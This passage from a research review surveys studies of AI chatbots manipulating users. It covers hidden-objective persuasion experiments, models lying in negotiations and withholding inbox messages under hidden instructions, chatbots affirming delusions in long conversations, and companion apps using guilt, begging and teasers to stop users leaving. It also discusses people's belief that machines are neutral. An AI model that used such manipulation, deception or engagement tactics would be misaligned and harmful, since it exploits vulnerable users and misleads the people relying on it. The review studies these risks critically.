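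Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns. One version of the model tried to help. The researchers gave a second version a hidden aim in the form of a points system, with 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three versions had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

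For purchases, people moved to a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another, in 28.3% of cases with the helpful version. This rose to 61.4% with the hidden aim and 59.6% with the added strategies. For emotional problems the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Sabour and colleagues measure these gaps with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

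The four comparisons with the helpful version gave effect sizes between 0.64 and 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

The list of strategies added almost nothing, which is consistent with the weak link between tactics and results in the Google DeepMind study. A company could mislead its customers this way just by putting the wrong goal in the AI's instructions, without help from an expert in psychology.

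Few participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the version with the hidden aim did so, as did 29% of those who talked to the version with strategies. For emotional problems, both figures were below 10%. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so some people may have had suspicions they did not mention. Still, at least three quarters of participants in every group called the chatbot helpful.

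These effects would probably be smaller in daily life. The products had no brand names and the user's problem was imaginary, so participants had little knowledge or feeling of their own to weigh against the advice. They also lost nothing by choosing badly.

### Personal data or a flood of facts

In the largest test so far, giving chatbots personal information about people made them only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some models received personal information, such as the participant's age, gender, party, earlier opinion and reasons for it. This increased the average effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of using the data added more than one point.

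The quantity of information mattered more. A model told only to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of further change. Storytelling and appeals to participants' own moral values were less effective than facts.

When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors did not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

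This result makes it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, because a listener given many facts quickly can have little chance to weigh them. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and few people could check 25 claims in that time. Someone who tires easily or loses track of what came earlier could check even fewer, and might be persuaded by the number of claims rather than their merit. Nobody has yet tested that explanation in these experiments.

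Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn, they had the model write at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. With this method, a small model with 8 billion parameters moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly as far as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Organisations with modest resources can therefore build persuasive systems.

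In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker.

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a person did. Claude was also better than the human persuaders at leading people to the right answer. Claude's advantage may come partly from its confident style, since its use of words like "completely" and "totally" accounted for some of the difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

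Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Salvi and colleagues in which models were more likely than human opponents to win agreement in conversation, and list it among experiments that gave participants no financial reason to persuade well or decide accurately. The evidence on whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

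The finding on personal data is also narrow, because age and party allegiance are weak indicators of whether someone is grieving, in debt or afraid of being alone, and exploiting these vulnerabilities may do little to change political opinions. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved.

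### Tests without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models on one another. These tests can measure propensity but not efficacy.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings: a negotiation, a debate, a shared village fund, a sale, a hiring-style committee and the sorting of an email inbox. They varied the instructions, the rewards and how useful manipulation would be. A model's manipulation rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sale.

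With only six models, a rank correlation must be close to 0.9 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so a moderate general tendency could still exist. But a buyer who wants a safe chatbot for an elderly parent should not rely on a good score in only one kind of test.

In some settings, instructions greatly affected how often models lied. According to a poster by Zaman and colleagues at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, no model lied in the negotiation when its instructions prohibited manipulation, but models lied in 30% to 59% of cases when the instructions permitted it. In the sale, the quality of the product mattered more than the instructions, and models misled buyers most when the truth would have lost the sale.

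The inbox test most closely resembles depending on an assistant. The model sorted 20 messages for a user, with a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never held these messages back, but Llama 3.3 held back about a fifth of them even when it was instructed that the topic must never affect how it handled a message. A user who no longer opens the inbox would have no easy way to discover the missing messages.

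*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 situations. GPT-4o played the user and also judged the conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 received the highest manipulation scores. They were also among the most capable models, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored much lower. Telling DeepSeek V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy reduced its emotional blackmail and its attempts to create dependence.

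Manipulation seemed to work very well in this test, as simulated users resisted less when a model's manipulation score was higher (a correlation of −0.89). Google DeepMind's human participants showed no comparable pattern. One likely reason is that GPT-4o scored both the manipulation and the resistance, so strong manipulation may have biased it toward scoring resistance as low. Simulated users may also respond to guilt or flattery like characters in stories, while real people are often just annoyed. Until researchers check them against people's responses, such scores are better evidence of what models write than of how it affects people.

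### Who is more easily moved

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the median belief moved by only 3.3 points out of 100 when the model served other interests, but the standard deviation was about 22. Most people hardly changed their minds, but a few changed them a lot. Some of this spread may be noise, since people do not use a 100-point scale consistently, but it raises the question of who changed their minds so much.

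Sabour and colleagues looked for an answer in the characteristics of their participants. They scored each decision as −1 for a harmful shift, 0 for no change and +1 for a beneficial one, and estimated how the score varied with 27 personal and situational variables:

- **Age and education.** Neither had a significant effect in either kind of decision.
- **Social support.** The study did not measure loneliness itself. People with less support did no worse to a statistically significant degree.
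- **Trust in AI.** Greater trust went with slightly worse purchases, but the result was not significant (P = 0.09).
- **Self-esteem.** People with lower self-esteem made worse purchases (P = 0.03). Ten points on the questionnaire corresponded to about 0.2 on the outcome scale, compared with about 0.6 for the hidden aim.
- **Cognitive ability.** The analysis did not include it.

The only other significant result was that people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours did better with emotional problems. Two significant results among 54 estimates is about what chance would produce, so the finding on self-esteem needs to be replicated. The analysis also pools people who talked to the helpful chatbot with people who talked to the manipulative ones, so it can suggest who made worse decisions overall but cannot show whether manipulation affected those people more.

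We also cannot conclude much about old people from the result for age, because the participants' average age was about 31. The researchers excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness and anyone who had never used an AI assistant. This protected people from distress, but it also removed most of those for whom manipulation would be most dangerous.

Sabour and colleagues found that, across all versions of the chatbot, people shifted toward harmful options more often when deciding about purchases (49%) than about emotional problems (32%). They suspect this is because people regard AI as objective about money, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

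The other studies have less strict entry requirements, but these still favour people who can manage on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues required fluent English and a short writing test. Google DeepMind's finance participants had to answer questions showing that they understood the investment. A person with moderate dementia would probably be excluded from either study before using the chatbot.

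These results do not establish a minimum effect for vulnerable users, although ill or isolated people may be easier to influence than the healthy adults studied. Participants in the quiz could not look anything up, and those in Google DeepMind's policy sessions could not leave the browser window. Many vulnerable people can ask a daughter, a nurse or a pharmacist. They may also hold firm views about their own house or medicines, which nobody holds about an invented supplement. Isolated people with no one to ask are more like the participants in this respect, and they have far more to lose.

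In the quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and people had stayed confident of the right one, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. To protect themselves this way, people have to recognise an error and remember it at the next question. Someone with a failing memory may recognise the error but forget it, and would then approach the chatbot each time as if it had never misled them.

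The sessions also lasted only a few minutes to about an hour, and most of the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Because this result comes from a single conversation about politics with an unfamiliar chatbot, it can't be used to estimate the effect on someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening.

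## How long conversations and attachment deepen dependence

Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may send it thousands of messages a year. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and some chatbots also keep notes on earlier ones. A reply that would be harmless alone can therefore do harm because of what came before it. Attachment makes this more likely, because a person who is fond of a chatbot comes back more often and finds it harder to stop.

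### When support feeds the problem

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, describe a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". The chatbot keeps offering something that helps many people, such as validation or reassurance, but that reinforces the habit keeping a particular user unwell.

Suppose the widower has been depressed since his wife died, and tells a chatbot that he can't face his Thursday lunch club. It replies that grief takes time and that he shouldn't force himself, which is what many friends would say. He writes that the others only pity him anyway. The chatbot treats his guess as a fact and answers that it makes sense to avoid people who make him feel small. He says that talking to it is easier than talking to them, and it tells him that it is always there. When he mentions that his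 daughter keeps urging him to go and asks how to make her stop, the chatbot drafts a polite text, which he sends to her.

Few safety tests would flag any of these four replies, but withdrawal helps keep depression going. Staying at home brings relief, so he is more likely to do so again the following week, and he never finds out whether the others really pity him. His daughter might have persuaded him to go, but she has stopped asking. The next evening he is a little lonelier, which gives him another reason to open the chatbot.

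The same reply can be good for one person and bad for another. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether the stove is really off feels better for a few minutes after being told it is, then needs to ask again. Enthusiasm suits most people with a business plan, but it can be dangerous for someone who is manic and hasn't slept for three days. A developer can't solve this with a list of forbidden phrases. After the widower's second message, a better reply would have asked what happened the last time he went, or whether he could manage half an hour. He might have liked that reply less, so a model trained on approval could learn to avoid it.

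### The SIM-VAIL audit

To find out how often chatbots fall into such loops under pressure, Weilnhammer and colleagues built an automated audit called SIM-VAIL. No patients took part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five conditions: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. Each user also wanted one of six things from the chatbot:

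- agreement with a belief
- reassurance that would let them avoid something
- a close or exclusive bond
- permission for, or help with, something risky
- agreement that their symptoms were nothing serious
- admiration for an extreme state of mind

This gave 30 profiles. A simulated user played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The simulated user had instructions to draw out a harmful reply without asking outright for anything forbidden, and could stop once it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behaviour in each whole conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn on the same scale.

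Scores worsened as conversations went on. They worsened fastest for users with mania or psychosis, who also had the worst scores overall, and more slowly for the other three conditions. They also worsened earlier when the user wanted a close bond or admiration. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the chatbot's replies worsened and then improved. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally fared best, except when they sought a close bond or help with something risky. Simulated users with none of the conditions made the same six kinds of request and received much safer replies, so the requests alone do not explain the results.

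The differences between chatbots were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. At least 518 of the 720 conversations with chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a reply that scored 7 or more. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to what people use now.

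A Claude judge might favour Claude. When GPT-5 played both the user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, worse than its 1.02 in the main audit but still better than any other chatbot's score there. However, a separate check found that models score their own replies more leniently than other models do, so Claude's lead may be smaller than it looks. Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 doctors rate a sample of exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, and with one another at only 0.41. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, but doctors often disagree about such replies.

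The researchers then tested whether one change could break the loop. They went back to the first reply in a conversation that had scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. This small improvement showed no clear sign of fading over the next five turns. In another test they rewrote the user's message instead, and the chatbot's next reply improved sharply. This shows how strongly the chatbots' replies depended on what the user wrote, although developers can't rewrite what a distressed person types.

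OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needs to improve. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That work covers suicide, self-harm and violence, so a user who gradually stops seeing his friends would not trigger it.

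SIM-VAIL can't show how common these loops are. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions, filters and memory that a finished product may have.

The five conditions do not include dementia, and it is hard to guess how the results would apply to people who have it. The simulated users remembered each reply and built on it. A person who forgets the replies may not escalate in the same way, but a chatbot that has kept the earlier messages could continue to build on them after the person has forgotten them.

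### What real conversations contain

The best evidence from real users comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, without showing the researchers the raw text. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life:

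- **Reality distortion.** The person may come to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirms that their colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion.** The person hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion.** The person hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, as when they send a break-up message that Claude wrote word for word.

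These categories record potential, since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

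About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations more often had the potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions when the users seemed more vulnerable or more dependent on Claude. Some users who seemed dependent asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some became distressed about message limits. In most conversations with marked dependence, the user had at least some human support, but in about a quarter, the user's support had collapsed.

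The transcripts also contain a loop much like the one in SIM-VAIL. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude agreed, and the user took the agreement as proof and went further. Claude agreed excessively far more often than it invented facts. People who asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages tended instead to ask for the same kind of help throughout.

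At its worst, this process reinforces delusions. In some conversations, Claude told people who believed they were prophets or targets of organised stalking that their beliefs were "CONFIRMED". Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of them expressed no regret. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who also had similar experiences, including the woman in the title.

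It is much harder to say whether a chatbot caused a delusion. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may seek out a chatbot because it is always available to listen, and might have become just as ill without it. The experiments with rewritten messages show that one reply affects the next, but they used a model to simulate the patient. Still, when a chatbot agrees with a false belief, the person loses a chance to doubt it, and an isolated person may have few other chances.

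Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which someone had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where the signs of harm often included regret, such as when people sent a message Claude had drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". This is a serious weakness in training on approval, because users marked down only the harm they had noticed.

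A company does not have to train directly on these ratings. Anthropic tested one of the programs that score replies during its training, using 360 invented prompts designed to lead a model to take over. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. The program did not favour these replies as users did, but it did not offset the users' preference either.

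This study has several limits. It counts conversations, so one person in crisis could account for dozens in a week. It treats each conversation separately, so it would miss dependence that grew over months. It covers only one company's product, and its automated classifier makes mistakes. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model changed, the users changed or people became more willing to confide in it. Because the study didn't randomly assign people to use Claude, vulnerability could lead to distortion or result from it.

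### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the psychosis or mania estimate to about 560,000 people a week and the suicide estimate to about 1.2 million. On the same basis, about 1.2 million would show signs of attachment.

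These numbers are very uncertain because even a small error rate can greatly distort estimates of something rare. Suppose 1,500 people in every million are truly attached, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than 40% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. When it asked clinicians to judge individual replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

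Prevalence among all users is also a poor guide to the people at greatest risk, who may rely on chatbots more than others do. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of surveyed adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Much of this contact looks like ordinary advice. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that, according to an OpenAI document obtained by the *New York Times*, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

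### What companion chatbots do at goodbye

So far, the harm has come mostly from chatbots going along with the user too readily. Some companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, also resist when the user tries to leave. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. The researchers then had GPT-4o hold 200 conversations with each of six popular companion apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges.

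Five of the six apps answered goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation, in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The tactics included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at a secret, begging, demands for an answer, ignoring the goodbye and descriptions of holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, never responded manipulatively.

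De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
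| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered it | 1.46 | 55 |
| A remark that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to leave, because it existed only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies must have caused the differences. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite. One person told the chatbot to take care of itself. Such replies from the chatbot are manipulation in the sense used here, because they keep people in the conversation without giving them a reason to stay.

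A minute and a half is not much harm, and the participants were ordinary adults using the chatbot for the first time. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, but De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship to work. It might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, which this experiment did not test.

Market pressure may not make companies drop the most effective tactic. In a further experiment, needy and coercive replies did the most to make people want to quit the app and complain about it to others, so a company that tracked complaints would drop those replies first. Replies that hinted at a secret kept people longest, and only 4% of those who answered them reacted negatively.

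Long-term users describe guilt. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on interviews and chat logs from people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. One person said her companion would suddenly beg her not to abandon it. She could make it write a different reply, but felt bad when she did. Others described companions that accused users of not really loving them, and one said these arguments used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. Some chatbots encouraged users to avoid friends or parents. General-purpose chatbots used a milder method, ending most answers with an offer to do more.

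Hiniker and colleagues collected examples but did not measure how common they are. The examples also can't show that a company planned any particular remark, since a model can learn clinging behaviour from novels.

### Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Many people say that these products help them, and there is evidence that they are right. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that conversations with an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of the studies they cite, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This relief is a real benefit to someone with nobody to call at night, and it does not depend on believing that the chatbot is a person.

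Relief and dependence can occur together, as several papers point out. One of them, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), describes a survey that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness than other companion users but also more problematic use. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a companion is harmless, as is their dependence that it doesn't help them.

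Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their relationships with other people. However, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two. This could be a healthy push towards other people or a sign that the chatbot left a need unmet. Either way, it is evidence against the fear that a few weeks of moderate use makes people lose interest in others.

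The largest of these trials lasted a month. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced it as joint work with the MIT Media Lab. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the researchers also analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. The researchers had expected voice mode to make a difference, but it did not. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

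The trial's randomisation supports the result about voice mode but not the last finding, about heavy use. The researchers chose at random who used voice mode, but the participants decided how much to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study, has the same difficulty. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how many had originally come for companionship. Apparently, some people who start using it for entertainment later use it for companionship.

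Continued heavy use went with lower wellbeing, and most of the link ran through time spent with other people in person. To estimate the size of that path, Zhang and colleagues multiplied its two steps, each measured in standard deviations. More intensive use went with less time in company (−0.17), and more time in company went with higher wellbeing (about 0.14):

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This effect is very small on average. It might still be large for a few people, but the study was not designed to find them.

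The order of events is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man who turned to Character.AI after his friends moved away would give the same answers as one who had replaced his friends with the chatbot. How much people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can't fully make up for the missing answers.

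Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots. About 15% of the sorted posts concerned addiction, dependence or the loss of human relationships, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. Accounts of relapse describe people who wanted to stop and couldn't, which is closer to dependence than heavy use is. The forums attract people with this problem, so the percentages don't show how common it is among users in general.

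A trial that randomly asked some heavy users to cut down, and followed them for a year, would separate cause from correlation much better than any of these studies. It would need to include people with very different lives. If chatbots harm people mainly by replacing human company, the widower has a lot to lose, because he has a lunch club and a daughter nearby. A housebound woman whose friends have all died has less company to lose and might gain more from a chatbot than he would, but she would also find it harder to give up. The people in Zhang and colleagues' second survey were 29 on average, and none was over 66.

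## Why people think machines are neutral, and what follows

People's interests can shape a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot itself has nothing to gain. When a widower's daughter tells him to leave her the house, he knows what she stands to gain, but when a chatbot gives him the same advice, he sees no adviser who would benefit. He can easily conclude that the advice is free of interests, bias or agenda because no person produced it. This assumption about computer output is called belief in machine neutrality.

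### How a machine acquires a bias

Amazon once built a program to screen job applications, and it marked down those that mentioned a women's chess club or a women's college. The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* and list three ways a program can come to discriminate, only the first of which requires anyone to intend the result. A programmer can write the prejudice in. The program can learn to copy the past decisions of prejudiced people. Or it can learn from accurate records of an unfair workplace. For example, it might score women lower because they left their jobs sooner, even though they left because of how the company treated them.

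Chatbots pick up similar patterns from their training text, and developers add others when they choose what to reward. A business that puts a chatbot on its website can add its own aim, like the hidden voucher objective that Jiang and colleagues tested. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave a model a political slant by attaching to each message a short instruction that the users did not know about.

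Some questions have no neutral answer. A parent deciding who inherits the house can treat both children equally by leaving it to both, or repay the daughter for her help by leaving it to her. A chatbot that calmly recommends either option has taken a side. *Irresponsible Counselors* makes this point about ethics and politics, and lists features of chatbots that make the side-taking hard to notice, including an encyclopedic tone, frequent mentions of "studies" and the habit of presenting an answer as a summary of existing views.

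### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that signs of a machine at work can trigger a mental shortcut, the machine heuristic. In Sundar's original example, a reader who learns that a machine chose a news story assumes that the choice is "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025, *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic*).

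Neutrality is only one of the traits people associate with machines. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person relies on the shortcut, and found six descriptions of machines that contribute to it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone may therefore follow a machine because it seems expert, without having any view about its fairness, or ignore it because it seems rigid.

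Applied to manipulation, the proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. **The user assumes that the machine has no motive.** The widower knows that his daughter has one, and that a salesman has one.
2. **The user does not look for a motive.** He might wonder why his daughter brought up the will, but it does not occur to him to ask why the chatbot did.
3. **Warning signs count for less.** If a salesman returned to the same product three times, the widower would become suspicious. When a chatbot does it, he may think that it is being thorough.
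4. **The user treats the output as fact.** What would have been one party's opinion becomes information, much as British courts accepted false shortfalls in the Post Office Horizon case.

Some arithmetic shows how much the first step could matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a person thinks a product has an even chance of being good. A disinterested adviser recommends 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, while an adviser who earns a commission recommends everything. If m is the probability that the adviser earns a commission, a recommendation multiplies the odds that the product is good by

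(m + 0.9 · (1 − m)) / (m + 0.1 · (1 − m))

When m is 0, the factor is 9, and the person should become 90% sure that the product is good. When m is 0.2, the factor is about 3.3, and the person should be only 77% sure. When m is 0.5, the person should be 63% sure. Someone who never considers a motive is in effect treating m as 0.

This sum applies to a recommendation given without reasons. When an adviser does give reasons, a person who can check them has less need to know who the adviser is. Someone too tired, ill or confused to check must rely mostly on the source, so a wrong assumption about the source should do them more harm. This prediction follows from the argument and needs testing.

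### Do people see machines as less biased?

Bigman and colleagues had Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening gave women lower ratings. Half learned that a human resources specialist had done the screening, and half that an algorithm had. The 230 people in the analysis then rated the screener from 0 to 100.

| Average rating of the screener | Algorithm | Human |
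|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Was motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |

The decisions were identical, yet people saw the algorithm's as less discriminatory. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021) had already asked whether people are more or less likely to see a disparity as biased when an algorithm produces it.

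The result is weaker than it may look. A score of 51 is the middle of the scale, and readers only found the algorithm more objective than a person who had just discriminated against women, which is a low standard. One of the three objectivity questions was whether the screener was "data-driven", which is also true of a biased algorithm.

In a second study, with 770 people, moral outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. People saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference. Bigman and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing what people knew about the programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage was 5.52 when the story did not mention them. It rose to 5.83, about the same as for a human, when their company was known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when women had founded the company and it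 paid both sexes equally.

People can therefore see a motive behind a machine once they learn about its makers. The last figure is a little worrying, though, because a good reputation made readers more lenient about the same harm. A companion chatbot from a company with a caring image might benefit from the same leniency.

Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged when an algorithm discriminated. Readers saw more prejudice in an algorithm when it was described as having tastes and opinions like a person's, but their outrage did not change. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more inclined to trust and forgive a human-like machine.

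All of these people were judging a stranger's misfortune. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments on taking advice. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from an image and forecasting how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate.

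Algorithm appreciation is often sensible, since algorithms outperform people at many forecasts. It is also weak evidence that people think algorithms are neutral, because hardly anyone has a reason to lie about how popular a song will be. The participants probably thought the algorithm was good at the task. The effect was weaker when the alternative was people's own estimates, which could still matter for vulnerable users. Someone who has learned to distrust their own memory may lack the confidence that led others to rely less on the algorithm.

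People tend to trust machines less on moral and personal questions. *Ruled by robots* (2024) summarises research in which people were willing to leave analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to leave it social ones, and judged algorithms less fair when used for work that seemed to need human judgment. This research suggests that the widower would trust a chatbot about inheritance tax but distrust it about which child deserves the house. Real users are less consistent. In Anthropic's study of conversations, some users asked Claude for moral verdicts on their partners, and in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one participant praised an AI's guidance on a personal conflict as "free from bias".

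### What surveys find

In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group. In 29 of those countries, fewer people trusted humans not to do so, according to TrendWatching's *54% trust AI not to discriminate, outpacing trust in humans*.

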